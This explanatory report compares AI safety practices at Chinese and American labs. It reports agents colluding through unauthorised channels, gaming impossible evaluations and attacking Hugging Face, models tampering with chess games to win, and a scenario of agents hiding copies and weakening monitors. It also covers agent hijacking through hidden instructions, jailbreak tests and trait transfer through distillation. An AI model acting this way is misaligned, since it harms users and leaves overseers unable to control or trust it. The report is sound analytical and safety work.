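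CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards "mixed" because the results varied so much from test to test. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But when given ten attack-building tasks from ExploitBench with no stated malicious purpose, it never refused. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

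These tests did not cover everything that matters:

- CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, while the American models had their developers' filters switched on. This is a fair comparison of what a criminal would face, but it doesn't show how well Z.ai protects its own service.
- The biology test measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. A confident wrong answer could count as a failure of the safeguards.
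- CAISI did not remove the model's trained refusals, as an attacker with the weights could, so real misuse would be easier than the results suggest.
- None of the safeguard tests looked for misalignment, such as whether the model would deceive its developer or sabotage its work.

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI is part of NIST, a standards agency. One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for its user. For example, an assistant sorting email might open a message containing instructions to send the user's password to a stranger.

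Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. The 12-fold ratio depends heavily on how rarely the American models failed. For example, failure rates of 12 per cent and 1 per cent would produce it. In a separate test, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

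The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented those results as proof that "American AI dominates", so the government had a clear interest in them. But CAISI later reported good results for GLM-5.2, a model from a Chinese lab. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks it tried on the model in 2026 worked. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones.

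Z.ai's commercial incentives may explain this improvement. A company that buys an AI agent will be angry if a stranger's email can take it over, so Z.ai has a commercial reason to prevent hijacking. The same customer loses nothing if GLM-5.2 helps someone else attack a bank. A following lab would therefore probably fix hijacking before it does much about misuse, which is roughly what CAISI found.

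### What Chinese rules require

American labs mostly set out their safety practices in voluntary documents, while Chinese labs focus more on what the government requires or seems likely to require. The Future of Life Institute explained this to its reviewers because a Chinese company could otherwise look careless just for making fewer written promises. It did not say whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow a draft government standard.

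China's binding rules are fairly demanding. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must register its algorithm, pass a security assessment before launch, label AI-generated content, and keep records of its training data. Regulators can suspend the service, remove the app from stores, or fine the company up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its turnover.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets the details of the security assessment. Its standards are officially voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has met its legal duties, so companies generally follow them. In its 2024 guidance, TC260 told developers to build a bank of questions that a model should refuse, on subjects such as subversion, terrorism and discrimination, and to check that the model refused at least 95 per cent of them.

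A Chinese lab may do extensive safety testing before launch without learning whether its model can help make a pathogen. No binding national rule in China explicitly addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models. China's chatbot rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they largely do not cover a model that someone downloads in Brazil.

Official guidance has moved further than the law. The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, warned that people could lose control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It recommended that developers test regularly for signs that a model could escape control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published a year later, adds concerns about AI that improves itself and that the technology might develop faster than people can foresee or control. It also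 has a separate appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. None of this is binding, but Chinese companies often treat such documents as advance notice of what regulators will want.

Safety concerns can narrow when they become requirements. A draft standard in Shanghai, for example, lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers a model might pose, but it would require developers to evaluate only a model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

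### Chinese research on catastrophic risk

The most detailed Chinese work on these risks comes from research institutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has government backing, tested 18 Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, self-replication, AI research without human control, and collusion between AI systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) describes a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross.

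In the 2025 tests, no model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it in biology and chemistry. No model crossed it for cyberattacks, but that result is badly out of date because the tests came before models such as Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Still, the study shows that a Chinese institution could run most of the tests that the Chinese developers' published documents lack.

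Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy that employs Gabriel Wagner, worked with the laboratory to write the risk management framework behind those tests. It also follows safety work at Chinese companies and explains it to foreign readers. Its staff can influence a lab by giving it a method to copy, but neither Concordia AI nor the laboratory can stop a release.

Several senior Chinese scientists have publicly expressed concern about AI risks for years. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in a statement from Beijing. They called for international red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their developers. Yi Zeng of Renmin University was one of the seven experts who graded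 the companies for the Future of Life Institute. This is strong evidence that people in Chinese AI know about the risks, but weaker evidence of what executives at DeepSeek or Moonshot think.

### Whether Beijing will restrict open releases

The Chinese government could have a larger effect than any lab's policy if it stopped companies from publishing the weights of their best models. In July, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to the country's strongest open models. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), argued that security comes from openness rather than barriers. In August, *Beyond Kimi K3* (CISS, 2026), from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, discussed how far open models could count as global public goods.

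The question was still unsettled in early December. If there were any limits, they had not stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 or Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro after Popa's report. DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights in its new policy, arguing that they support research, make models more transparent and help society defend itself.

The Chinese government might want to limit access to model weights for safety, to keep foreign rivals from using Chinese work, or both. The reason would affect how the limits are designed, but either kind would be hard to apply only to foreigners, because anyone in China who can download the weights can quickly send them abroad. An effective limit would probably mean not publishing the weights at all.

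If Chinese labs had stopped publishing their best weights, misuse might have fallen less than expected. Assuming American companies kept publishing theirs, criminals could still have used Amazon's Ergo, which is only about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Researchers would also have lost the ability to test the best Chinese models as thoroughly as CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which required downloading the model.

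### Lack of concern, or lack of resources and pressure

One explanation for the weaker safety practices at labs behind the frontier is that the people running them don't take catastrophic risks very seriously. If so, their practices would probably stay weak as their models approach the frontier, except where someone forces them to change. These labs would probably skip even precautions that take little money or effort.

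Another explanation is that the labs have had too little money, or too little reason, to do more safety work. A lab whose model is clearly worse than ones already available adds little danger by releasing it, and a small company short of chips will put most of its staff on catching up. On this view, practices should improve as the models become more dangerous, the companies get richer, and governments and customers start asking about safety.

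The timing fits the second explanation fairly well. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Moonshot reduced its model's hacking skill in October, and DeepSeek published its policy in December. By then, all three had released models within months of the frontier. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a Concordia AI researcher took Z.ai's delay as a sign that Chinese labs were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

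Lack of money probably limited safety work at these labs for a while. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which is small for a company training frontier models. But Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, so it can now afford a larger safety team. Lack of money also never explained why labs skipped the cheapest precautions. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment showed that filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is cheap, and publishing the results of tests already done costs almost nothing.

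xAI is a difficult case for anyone who expects money and strong models to bring better practices. It had both, and it fell from fourth place to seventh between the institute's last two comparisons. Mistral looks more like a case of low concern, since the reviewers found that its leaders consistently played down the risks and sometimes dismissed them.

Outside pressure seems to explain the Chinese labs' recent changes better than money does. DeepSeek's four risks closely match the four in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also uses the term "systemic risk". DeepSeek may have written the policy partly with European regulators in mind. By December, Americans had also been complaining about Chinese models for months, and investigators had linked a DeepSeek model to the attacks on South Korean banks.

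Pressure from regulators mostly affects what outsiders can see, such as whether a lab publishes a safety policy or puts its staff on a committee. A lab could also do these things out of concern about the risks, so the two motives are hard to tell apart. The difference should appear when caution would put a lab at a serious disadvantage, for instance if DeepSeek finished an L3 model just as Moonshot was about to release a similar one. If the safety analysis were unclear, a lab worried about the risks would hold back the weights, while one that mainly wanted to satisfy regulators would be tempted to interpret the analysis as showing an adequate safety margin.

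Reaching the frontier also brings competitive pressure to weaken safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend partly on what their competitors do. If the most safety-conscious companies loosen their promises when rivals get close, those rivals seem unlikely to make stronger ones when they reach the frontier.

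### Whether published frameworks measure safety

All of this relies heavily on published frameworks and other documents, and the institute itself says that companies' promises are an unreliable guide to what they do. It often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little about them. This is a particular problem when assessing Chinese labs that report mainly to regulators.

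The grades give this objection some support. The reviewers also graded "current harms", which covers safety benchmark scores and known incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba, which had no published frameworks, both got a C-, while Meta and xAI, which had frameworks, got a D- and an F. xAI had also reported that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor, but the reviewers found no procedure linking bad test results to release decisions. But Anthropic had the best grade for both its framework and current harms, and DeepSeek and Mistral did badly on both.

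A published safety framework is still useful because outsiders can check the company's conduct against it. Anthropic had put its promise to pause in writing, so people could see that it later retreated from it. Outsiders can't check Alibaba this way because it hasn't published a framework. A framework is also evidence that someone at the company has thought about what would be too dangerous, though that person may have little power.

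Direct tests such as CAISI's avoid some of these problems, but they measure refusals, which matter less once the weights are public. For a lab that publishes weights, the best evidence is what it has given up for safety. Z.ai gave up two weeks, and Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking skill. Neither is publicly known to have withheld the weights of a finished model because the model was too dangerous.

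## Misalignment when many developers can build similar systems

Unlike misuse, misalignment could cause harm that nobody intends, so each additional developer able to build a powerful system adds some chance of disaster even if all its customers are honest. How much it adds depends on whether failures at different developers would be independent or correlated, and on whether anyone could contain a misaligned system.

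### From one developer to five

Suppose developer *i* has probability *pᵢ* of producing a dangerously misaligned system over the next few years. It avoids doing so with probability 1 − *pᵢ*. If the developers' failures are independent, the probability that all *n* of them avoid it is the product of those numbers, and the probability of at least one failure is whatever remains:

*P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

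If each developer has a 5 per cent chance of building a misaligned system, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of five developers fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 per cent. But if the failures are perfectly correlated, so that either every developer fails or none does, the chance is 5 per cent, the same as with one developer.

Developers that use similar methods probably fall somewhere between those extremes. Suppose a flaw in the methods they share makes all of them fail with probability *s*, and each developer also has a probability *q* of failing through a mistake of its own. Then

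*P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ*

If each developer's total risk is still 5 per cent and about half of it comes from the shared flaw, five developers have a 14.4 per cent chance of at least one failure.

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real developers will differ. Weaker safety practices at trailing labs are some reason to expect a higher *p* for them, although their weaker models may also be less able to do serious damage.

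Adding developers makes the total risk much higher, but one developer's precautions still reduce it. If a lone developer halves a 5 per cent risk, the total falls by 2.5 percentage points. If one of five independent developers, each starting with a 5 per cent risk, does the same, the total falls from 22.6 per cent to 20.6, about four fifths as much.

A misaligned system must also escape control to cause a catastrophe. Let *uᵢ* be the probability that nobody contains developer *i*'s system in time. If failures and containment are independent across developers,

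*P(uncontained failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁u₁) … (1 − pₙuₙ)*

If five developers each have a 5 per cent chance of failure, and half of all failures go uncontained, the chance of at least one uncontained failure is 11.9 per cent. If only a fifth go uncontained, the chance falls to 4.9 per cent, about the same as the 5 per cent risk from a single developer whose failure nobody could contain.

Correlation between developers' alignment failures makes a failure less likely but harder to contain, because other developers may be the ones who have to contain it. When the five developers fail independently, about nine failures in ten involve only one of them, and the other four still have aligned systems to use against the misaligned one. When all five fail together, no aligned system of similar strength is left.

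### How alike the failures would be

Frontier labs train large neural networks on much of the same public text and then reward them for completing tasks. Google DeepMind described a hypothetical coding system that learned to get its changes accepted instead of writing good code. The problem came from a kind of reward that any lab might use, so labs in Beijing and San Francisco could make the same mistake independently.

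Labs choose different goals for their models and collect different feedback, which makes the models less likely to be misaligned in the same way. In the discussion under *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), an essay by the Harvard computer scientist Barak, one reader argued that if alignment failed, different AI systems would be misaligned for the same reason. Another replied that systems from different companies would have very different values, but neither offered any measurements.

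Distillation is one possible source of correlated faults that researchers have measured. If Chinese labs train on the answers of American models, their own models might pick up some of the American models' faults along with their skills. Experiments in 2025 by Cloud and colleagues suggested that removing bad answers from the training data might not be enough to prevent this.

Researchers took a model with a known preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers also came to prefer owls, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the preference passed on when both models came from the same base model (the network before developers fine-tune it for a particular use). It did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

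*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A liking for owls slightly changes which numbers a network produces, and how they change depends on the network's internal structure. A student model that started from the same weights connects owls with the same numbers, so learning the numbers also moves it towards owls. In a network that started from different weights, those numbers may be unrelated to owls.

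If that condition always held, this hidden route would not exist between models that started from different weights, such as Claude and Kimi, but it would still exist between models that different companies fine-tuned from the same download, and between successive versions of one lab's model. Open weights could then increase correlation more than distillation from closed models does.

### Passing on more than a liking for owls

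A preference for owls is harmless, so Dubiński and colleagues tested more worrying traits. They used a chess environment in which a model can beat its opponent only by tampering with the game. They altered a Qwen model to cheat, had it write number sequences, and trained fresh copies of the original model on those sequences. The copies tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, against 10.9 per cent for the original model. Control copies, trained on numbers from models that had not been altered to cheat, tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent of games.

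The researchers also trained a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Student models trained only on that model's number sequences answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time when a prompt contained such a name, and never otherwise. Students can therefore also pick up a trait that appears only under a particular condition, which matters because a dangerous model might behave well in nearly every test.

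In the chess experiment and the main French one, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. A company that collects answers from a rival's closed model usually gets only the text. With text alone, the French experiment needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the effect was weaker. The condition on base models also held when Dubiński and colleagues tested another skill, counting letters. Answers from a Qwen model trained to count letters improved another copy of Qwen but did not improve a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family.

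Subliminal learning is arguably too fragile to matter much. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and largely disappeared when they changed the general instructions placed before each question. In one test, a student model trained on numbers from a model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in half its answers under the old instructions, but in only 13 per cent with no instructions. The starting rate was 9 per cent.

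However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer while training a whole model. They also got it between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, so a shared base model isn't necessary, though the effect was usually much smaller without one. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of training runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, and the typical increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. Between two different architectures, 14 per cent did, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. Most of these models had 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

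Training on numbers is an artificial test, since real distillation uses answers to real questions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk hurting people to meet a business goal. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They then trained a copy of a smaller IBM model, Granite, on each set. In a test that pits an operational goal against human safety, the cautious teacher's student avoided harm 52 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the reckless teacher's student. Safety training by supervised fine-tuning made the students less cautious. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, made them more cautious, but the reckless teacher's student still avoided harm less often than a student of the unaltered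 Qwen model.

Granite showed almost no such effect with a Mistral teacher, and the students' tendency to answer harmful requests had no consistent relationship to the teacher's. A student therefore won't necessarily copy all of its teacher's safety-related behavior.

Two other experiments found that traits can transfer between model families. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an agent based on Meta's Llama to delete things unnecessarily, then removed every example of deletion from the data they used to train student models. The students, including one based on Qwen, still became more destructive on average, though results varied widely between training runs. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen model that it was GPT and trained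 a Gemma model on 100,000 of its outputs, none of which mentioned GPT. The Gemma model then ranked GPT as its most likely identity. The large amounts of data used in industrial distillation may therefore partly make up for a difference in base model.

These experiments give reason to doubt that a Chinese model trained on American models' answers is fully independent of its teachers. They don't show that a lab distilling a scheming model would get another scheming model, because in all of them researchers deliberately gave the teacher a fairly simple trait, and students generally acquired a weaker version of it.

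A following lab that distils from a careful leader might end up with a lower *p* than it would have reached alone. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment, and that well-aligned teachers could realign a misaligned student. But with followers distilling from the leader, the world's risk would depend more on the leader, and its mistakes would spread further.

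### The leaders can fail too

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is strong evidence that the risk from leading labs is not close to zero, because the agents that broke in belonged to OpenAI and were running inside its own evaluation. Concern about the labs behind the leaders can make this risk look negligible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI gave agents hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. The agents worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do any of this, so it counts as misalignment.

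The attack was still some way short of an attempt to take power. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A month before the attack, METR had reported in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions when tasks were hard, but that it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

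The incident provides some evidence about correlation and containment, but we can't infer from it whether *p* is 1 per cent or 20. One unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity. Hundreds of agents running the same model may all share the same fault, so it would be a mistake to count them as hundreds of independent risks. In this case, the agents also helped one another.

OpenAI's containment worked less well than planned. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Greenblatt adds that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that labs could no longer guarantee agents would stay inside their test environments. If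 a leading lab can miss such behaviour in its own systems, *u* is probably not small at labs with fewer staff and less monitoring.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives a more alarming reading. Cotra, another of the investigators, felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The takeover Cotra has in mind would start inside an AI company, where agents would keep a hidden group of copies running, weaken the systems meant to catch them, and recruit later models. Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be able to set up such a group within six months. This is a personal judgement about a trend, and the agents in July were not trying hard to stay hidden. But in this scenario the company with the best models is the most dangerous place for a failure, since its agents would have the most capable successors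 to recruit.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how likely another lab is to have the same problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR would need to find out why such incidents happen, including full records, interviews with staff, and experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Those experiments would also help to estimate how correlated failures are across labs. Other labs should expect similar trouble if the cause were a common way of rewarding agents, but would have less to worry about if it were specific to one OpenAI model.

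### Using aligned systems to contain misaligned ones

Barak gives the best-known argument that having many developers could make a misalignment failure survivable. With its nuclear arsenal, North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are far stronger. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. On this view, humanity could survive even a misaligned superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything) as long as aligned systems had much more computing power.

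In the exchange under the essay, Barak says that the advantage over a misaligned system must resemble America's over North Korea rather than America's over Russia. This is hard to achieve when rival states have models only a few months apart. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so a misaligned system at a Chinese lab might well face a large enough advantage. But a misaligned system at the leading American lab could control much of that computing power itself.

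One critic in the same discussion expected powerful AI to produce about a hundred years of technological progress in five. Many lethal technologies might appear in that time, and aligned systems would need a defence against every one. The critic pointed out that a defence can be possible in principle but beyond the technology of the time, as stopping an asteroid was in 1825.

If twenty years of progress happened in one year, a five-month lag would equal about eight years of progress at the old rate. That gap would help an aligned leader contain a misaligned follower, but it would give a misaligned leader the same advantage over everyone else.

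Legal limits also make containment harder, especially across borders. A company can defend its own computers, and police can act against a system that breaks the law in their territory, but a misaligned system can break into any computer it can reach. Suppose American officials believe that a system in a Chinese data centre is preparing an attack. They can't legally shut it down if its owner disagrees, and disabling it with the military or an intelligence agency could look like an act of war. The owner might even want the system to gain power. A government that would quickly accept foreign help with a virus outbreak may refuse to let a rival inspect its most valuable computers.

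A misaligned system may also need to succeed in only one area. Suppose defenders have a 95 per cent chance of stopping it in each of five areas, such as hacking, biology and the manipulation of officials. If those chances are independent, the system has a 22.6 per cent chance of succeeding in at least one, the same calculation as for five developers. Biology is the most likely weak point, because vaccines and other defences take so long to deploy. Excellent computer security would do little to help if the system could succeed with one engineered pathogen.

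But an attack within one area usually has several steps, and defenders may need to stop only one of them. A system trying to release a pathogen must escape its developer's control, obtain materials, find someone to do the physical work, and avoid detection. If each step independently has a 50 per cent chance of success, the plan succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. Defenders also have legal access to money, factories and police, while a system in hiding has to steal what it needs or trick people into supplying it. So attackers don't necessarily have the advantage in most areas.

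Having models from several developers can also help. After American providers' filters blocked its requests, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents. It would have had fewer ways to respond if OpenAI had owned every capable model. But an open-weight model like GLM-5.2 is harder to contain, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Aligned systems under many owners

Even if every developer solved alignment, that might not be enough to keep the peace. Developers would probably build AI that follows orders, since this looks easier than giving a system a sound concern for everyone, and the people in charge would prefer it. The first owner of a very powerful system could try to stop anyone else from building one, but that would mean sabotaging foreign projects and then watching the whole world for new ones. The owner might be unwilling to do this or might fail.

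Such systems would then spread to more owners, and some of the systems could improve themselves. An owner could order a system to hide, grow stronger and seize control. If whoever attacked first would win, even an owner who wanted peace would have a reason to attack first. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody attacked. Unlike in the usual version, there may be no second round to punish the attacker. The chance that at least one owner attacks rises with the number of owners.

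None of the systems in this story is misaligned. The disaster results from a mix of misuse and structural risk, so reducing every *pᵢ* to zero would not prevent it.

The argument depends on attack being much easier than defence, which is in tension with its earlier step. If the first attack reliably wins, the first owner could have stopped the others fairly easily. If stopping them is too hard even for an owner with a head start, a later surprise attack should often fail too. Both steps could still hold, because an early attack might be possible but would kill so many people that the owner puts it off, and waiting could leave the owner with a worse choice.

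Defensive work is useful against both a first strike by a system's owner and a misaligned system acting alone. Defences good enough to make an owner doubt that a first strike would work also limit the misaligned system, while a pathogen or cyberattack that nobody can stop makes both situations dangerous. Obedient systems might also warn their owners that a war would end badly for everyone, although owners can ignore the advice.

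The number of owners also matters. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided nuclear war with one another. A handful of governments with powerful AI might likewise avoid attacking one another with it for a while. Hundreds of private owners seem much less likely to do so, particularly if one could attack without being identified and punished.

### When the builder's nationality hardly matters

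The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, argues that neither a good owner nor a good defence would help. MIRI's *The Problem* says of artificial superintelligence (ASI), "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies," and applies this equally to companies, armies, democracies and dictatorships. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

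They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its developer wants, and that almost any other goal would lead it to seek resources and control. It would have a reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence with different goals, because that system could threaten it. It would also invent new technology far faster than people could respond.

MIRI believes that the model's *p* and *u* are both close to 1. If one developer has a 90 per cent chance of an uncontainable failure, four more can raise the chance of disaster by at most 10 percentage points. If MIRI is right, the builder's nationality makes almost no difference to the outcome. The number of countries still matters for MIRI's remedy, a worldwide halt, because every country able to build a superintelligence would have to take part.

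The table shows how much the total risk falls, in percentage points, when one of five developers halves its own *p*. In the first two rows, the leader has a *p* of 5 per cent and each of the four followers has 10 per cent. The numbers are again invented, and failures are independent.

| Assumption | Leader halves its *p* | One follower halves its *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Others fail to contain the leader's system 80% of the time and a follower's 10% of the time | 1.9 | 0.5 |
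| Nobody can contain any failure | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Nobody can contain any failure, and every developer's *p* is 90% | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |

In the first row, the strongest system matters most, because other developers' systems can usually handle weaker ones. In the second, careless followers matter more. In the third, no single developer can do much by being careful, which is close to MIRI's reason for wanting everyone to stop.

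The third row depends on two strong assumptions, that alignment will almost certainly fail and that nothing could contain the result. MIRI defends the first partly by arguing that tests on weaker systems reveal little about one that could take over. This is a fair concern about testing, but it doesn't show that the chance of failure is near 90 per cent rather than, say, 20. The second requires one system to become far stronger than all others before anyone can respond. If progress is gradual and several labs stay within months of one another, aligned systems of nearly the same strength could be available to contain one that fails, provided they don't all share its flaw. But if AI starts to improve itself quickly, even a lead of a few weeks could be too large for the others to overcome.

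## Racing between states, and agreements to limit it

A developer's chance of producing a misaligned system depends partly on its rivals, since competition leaves less time for testing. Researchers count this pressure as a structural risk, along with war, a slow loss of human influence, and domination by one state or company. As rival countries' models become similarly capable, some of these risks grow and others shrink.

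### Four dangers that parity changes differently

The clearest increase is in the pressure to cut safety work. A lab two years ahead can spend three extra months on testing and still release first, but a lab 64 days ahead, as Anthropic was when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, would fall behind.

Parity's effect on the risk of war is harder to predict. A trailing state has less reason to fear that the leader will disarm it, and so less reason to escalate early. But when rivals are nearly equal, a small advantage could decide a crisis, so each side has more reason to hand decisions to fast AI systems and to worry about systems the other hasn't released.

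Human influence could also shrink without a war or a misaligned system. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that governments look after people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI systems do most of the work and much of the fighting, a government can ignore its citizens with fewer consequences. Citizens might use their votes to keep a share of wealth and power, but they would have to do so before strikes and protests lost their force.

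Foreign rivals add to the pressure to automate. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that protects human jobs may fall behind one that automates them. But competition between companies in a single country has much the same effect, so the pressure probably changes little if foreign rivals are four months behind instead of eight. Parity matters more when a country tries to slow automation to keep people in charge, because it would lose ground to its rivals sooner.

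Parity probably reduces the danger that one state uses AI to dominate the others. To disarm a nuclear power, a state would need a large technological lead and enough time to use it, and a rival a few months behind would soon have similar tools. In a very fast takeoff, however, a few months' lead might be enough.

Parity in AI between rival countries does little to stop someone from seizing power within one of them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials can refuse. A leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only that leader, or someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that a whole government uses. Parity may even help a government justify putting all its AI development into one secret project. Open-weight models offer some protection, because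 courts, journalists and opposition parties can use them when a government keeps the best closed models for itself.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of the pressure to cut safety. The model works in four steps.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for all of them.
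3. The team with the highest *c − s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

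The safety level that each team chooses depends on what the teams know. If they know nothing about capability, including their own, everyone chooses

*s = μ / (ne)*

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

*s = c / (1 + e(n − 1))*

And if everyone knows everything, the safety level of the winning team is

*s = Δ / e*

where *Δ* is its lead in capability over the second team. In all three cases *s* stops at 1. The last formula comes from asking when the second team would bother to overtake. It could win by choosing a safety level just below *s − Δ*, which would be worth about *s − Δ* to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its safety level until those two amounts are equal, which happens at *Δ / e*.

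The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When enmity is low, however, adding a team can reduce the danger, because the best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two and can take more precautions. Danger also tends to rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak can win only by skimping on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to skimp too. But when skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be slightly safer than teams that know only their own.

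In this model, the following lab's lag is roughly *Δ*, the leader's advantage, so a shorter lag makes the leader less careful even if its own skill and values haven't changed. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader's advantage falls from 0.4 to 0.2, its safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

These figures depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, that every precaution slows a team down, and that each team chooses once and can't react to the others. In reality, labs release a new model every few months, and some safety work improves the product, as when Z.ai made its agents harder to hijack.

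### Whether a large enough danger stops the race

Two models published in 2026 give opposite results on whether rivals slow down once the danger is big enough to frighten them, as many people expect.

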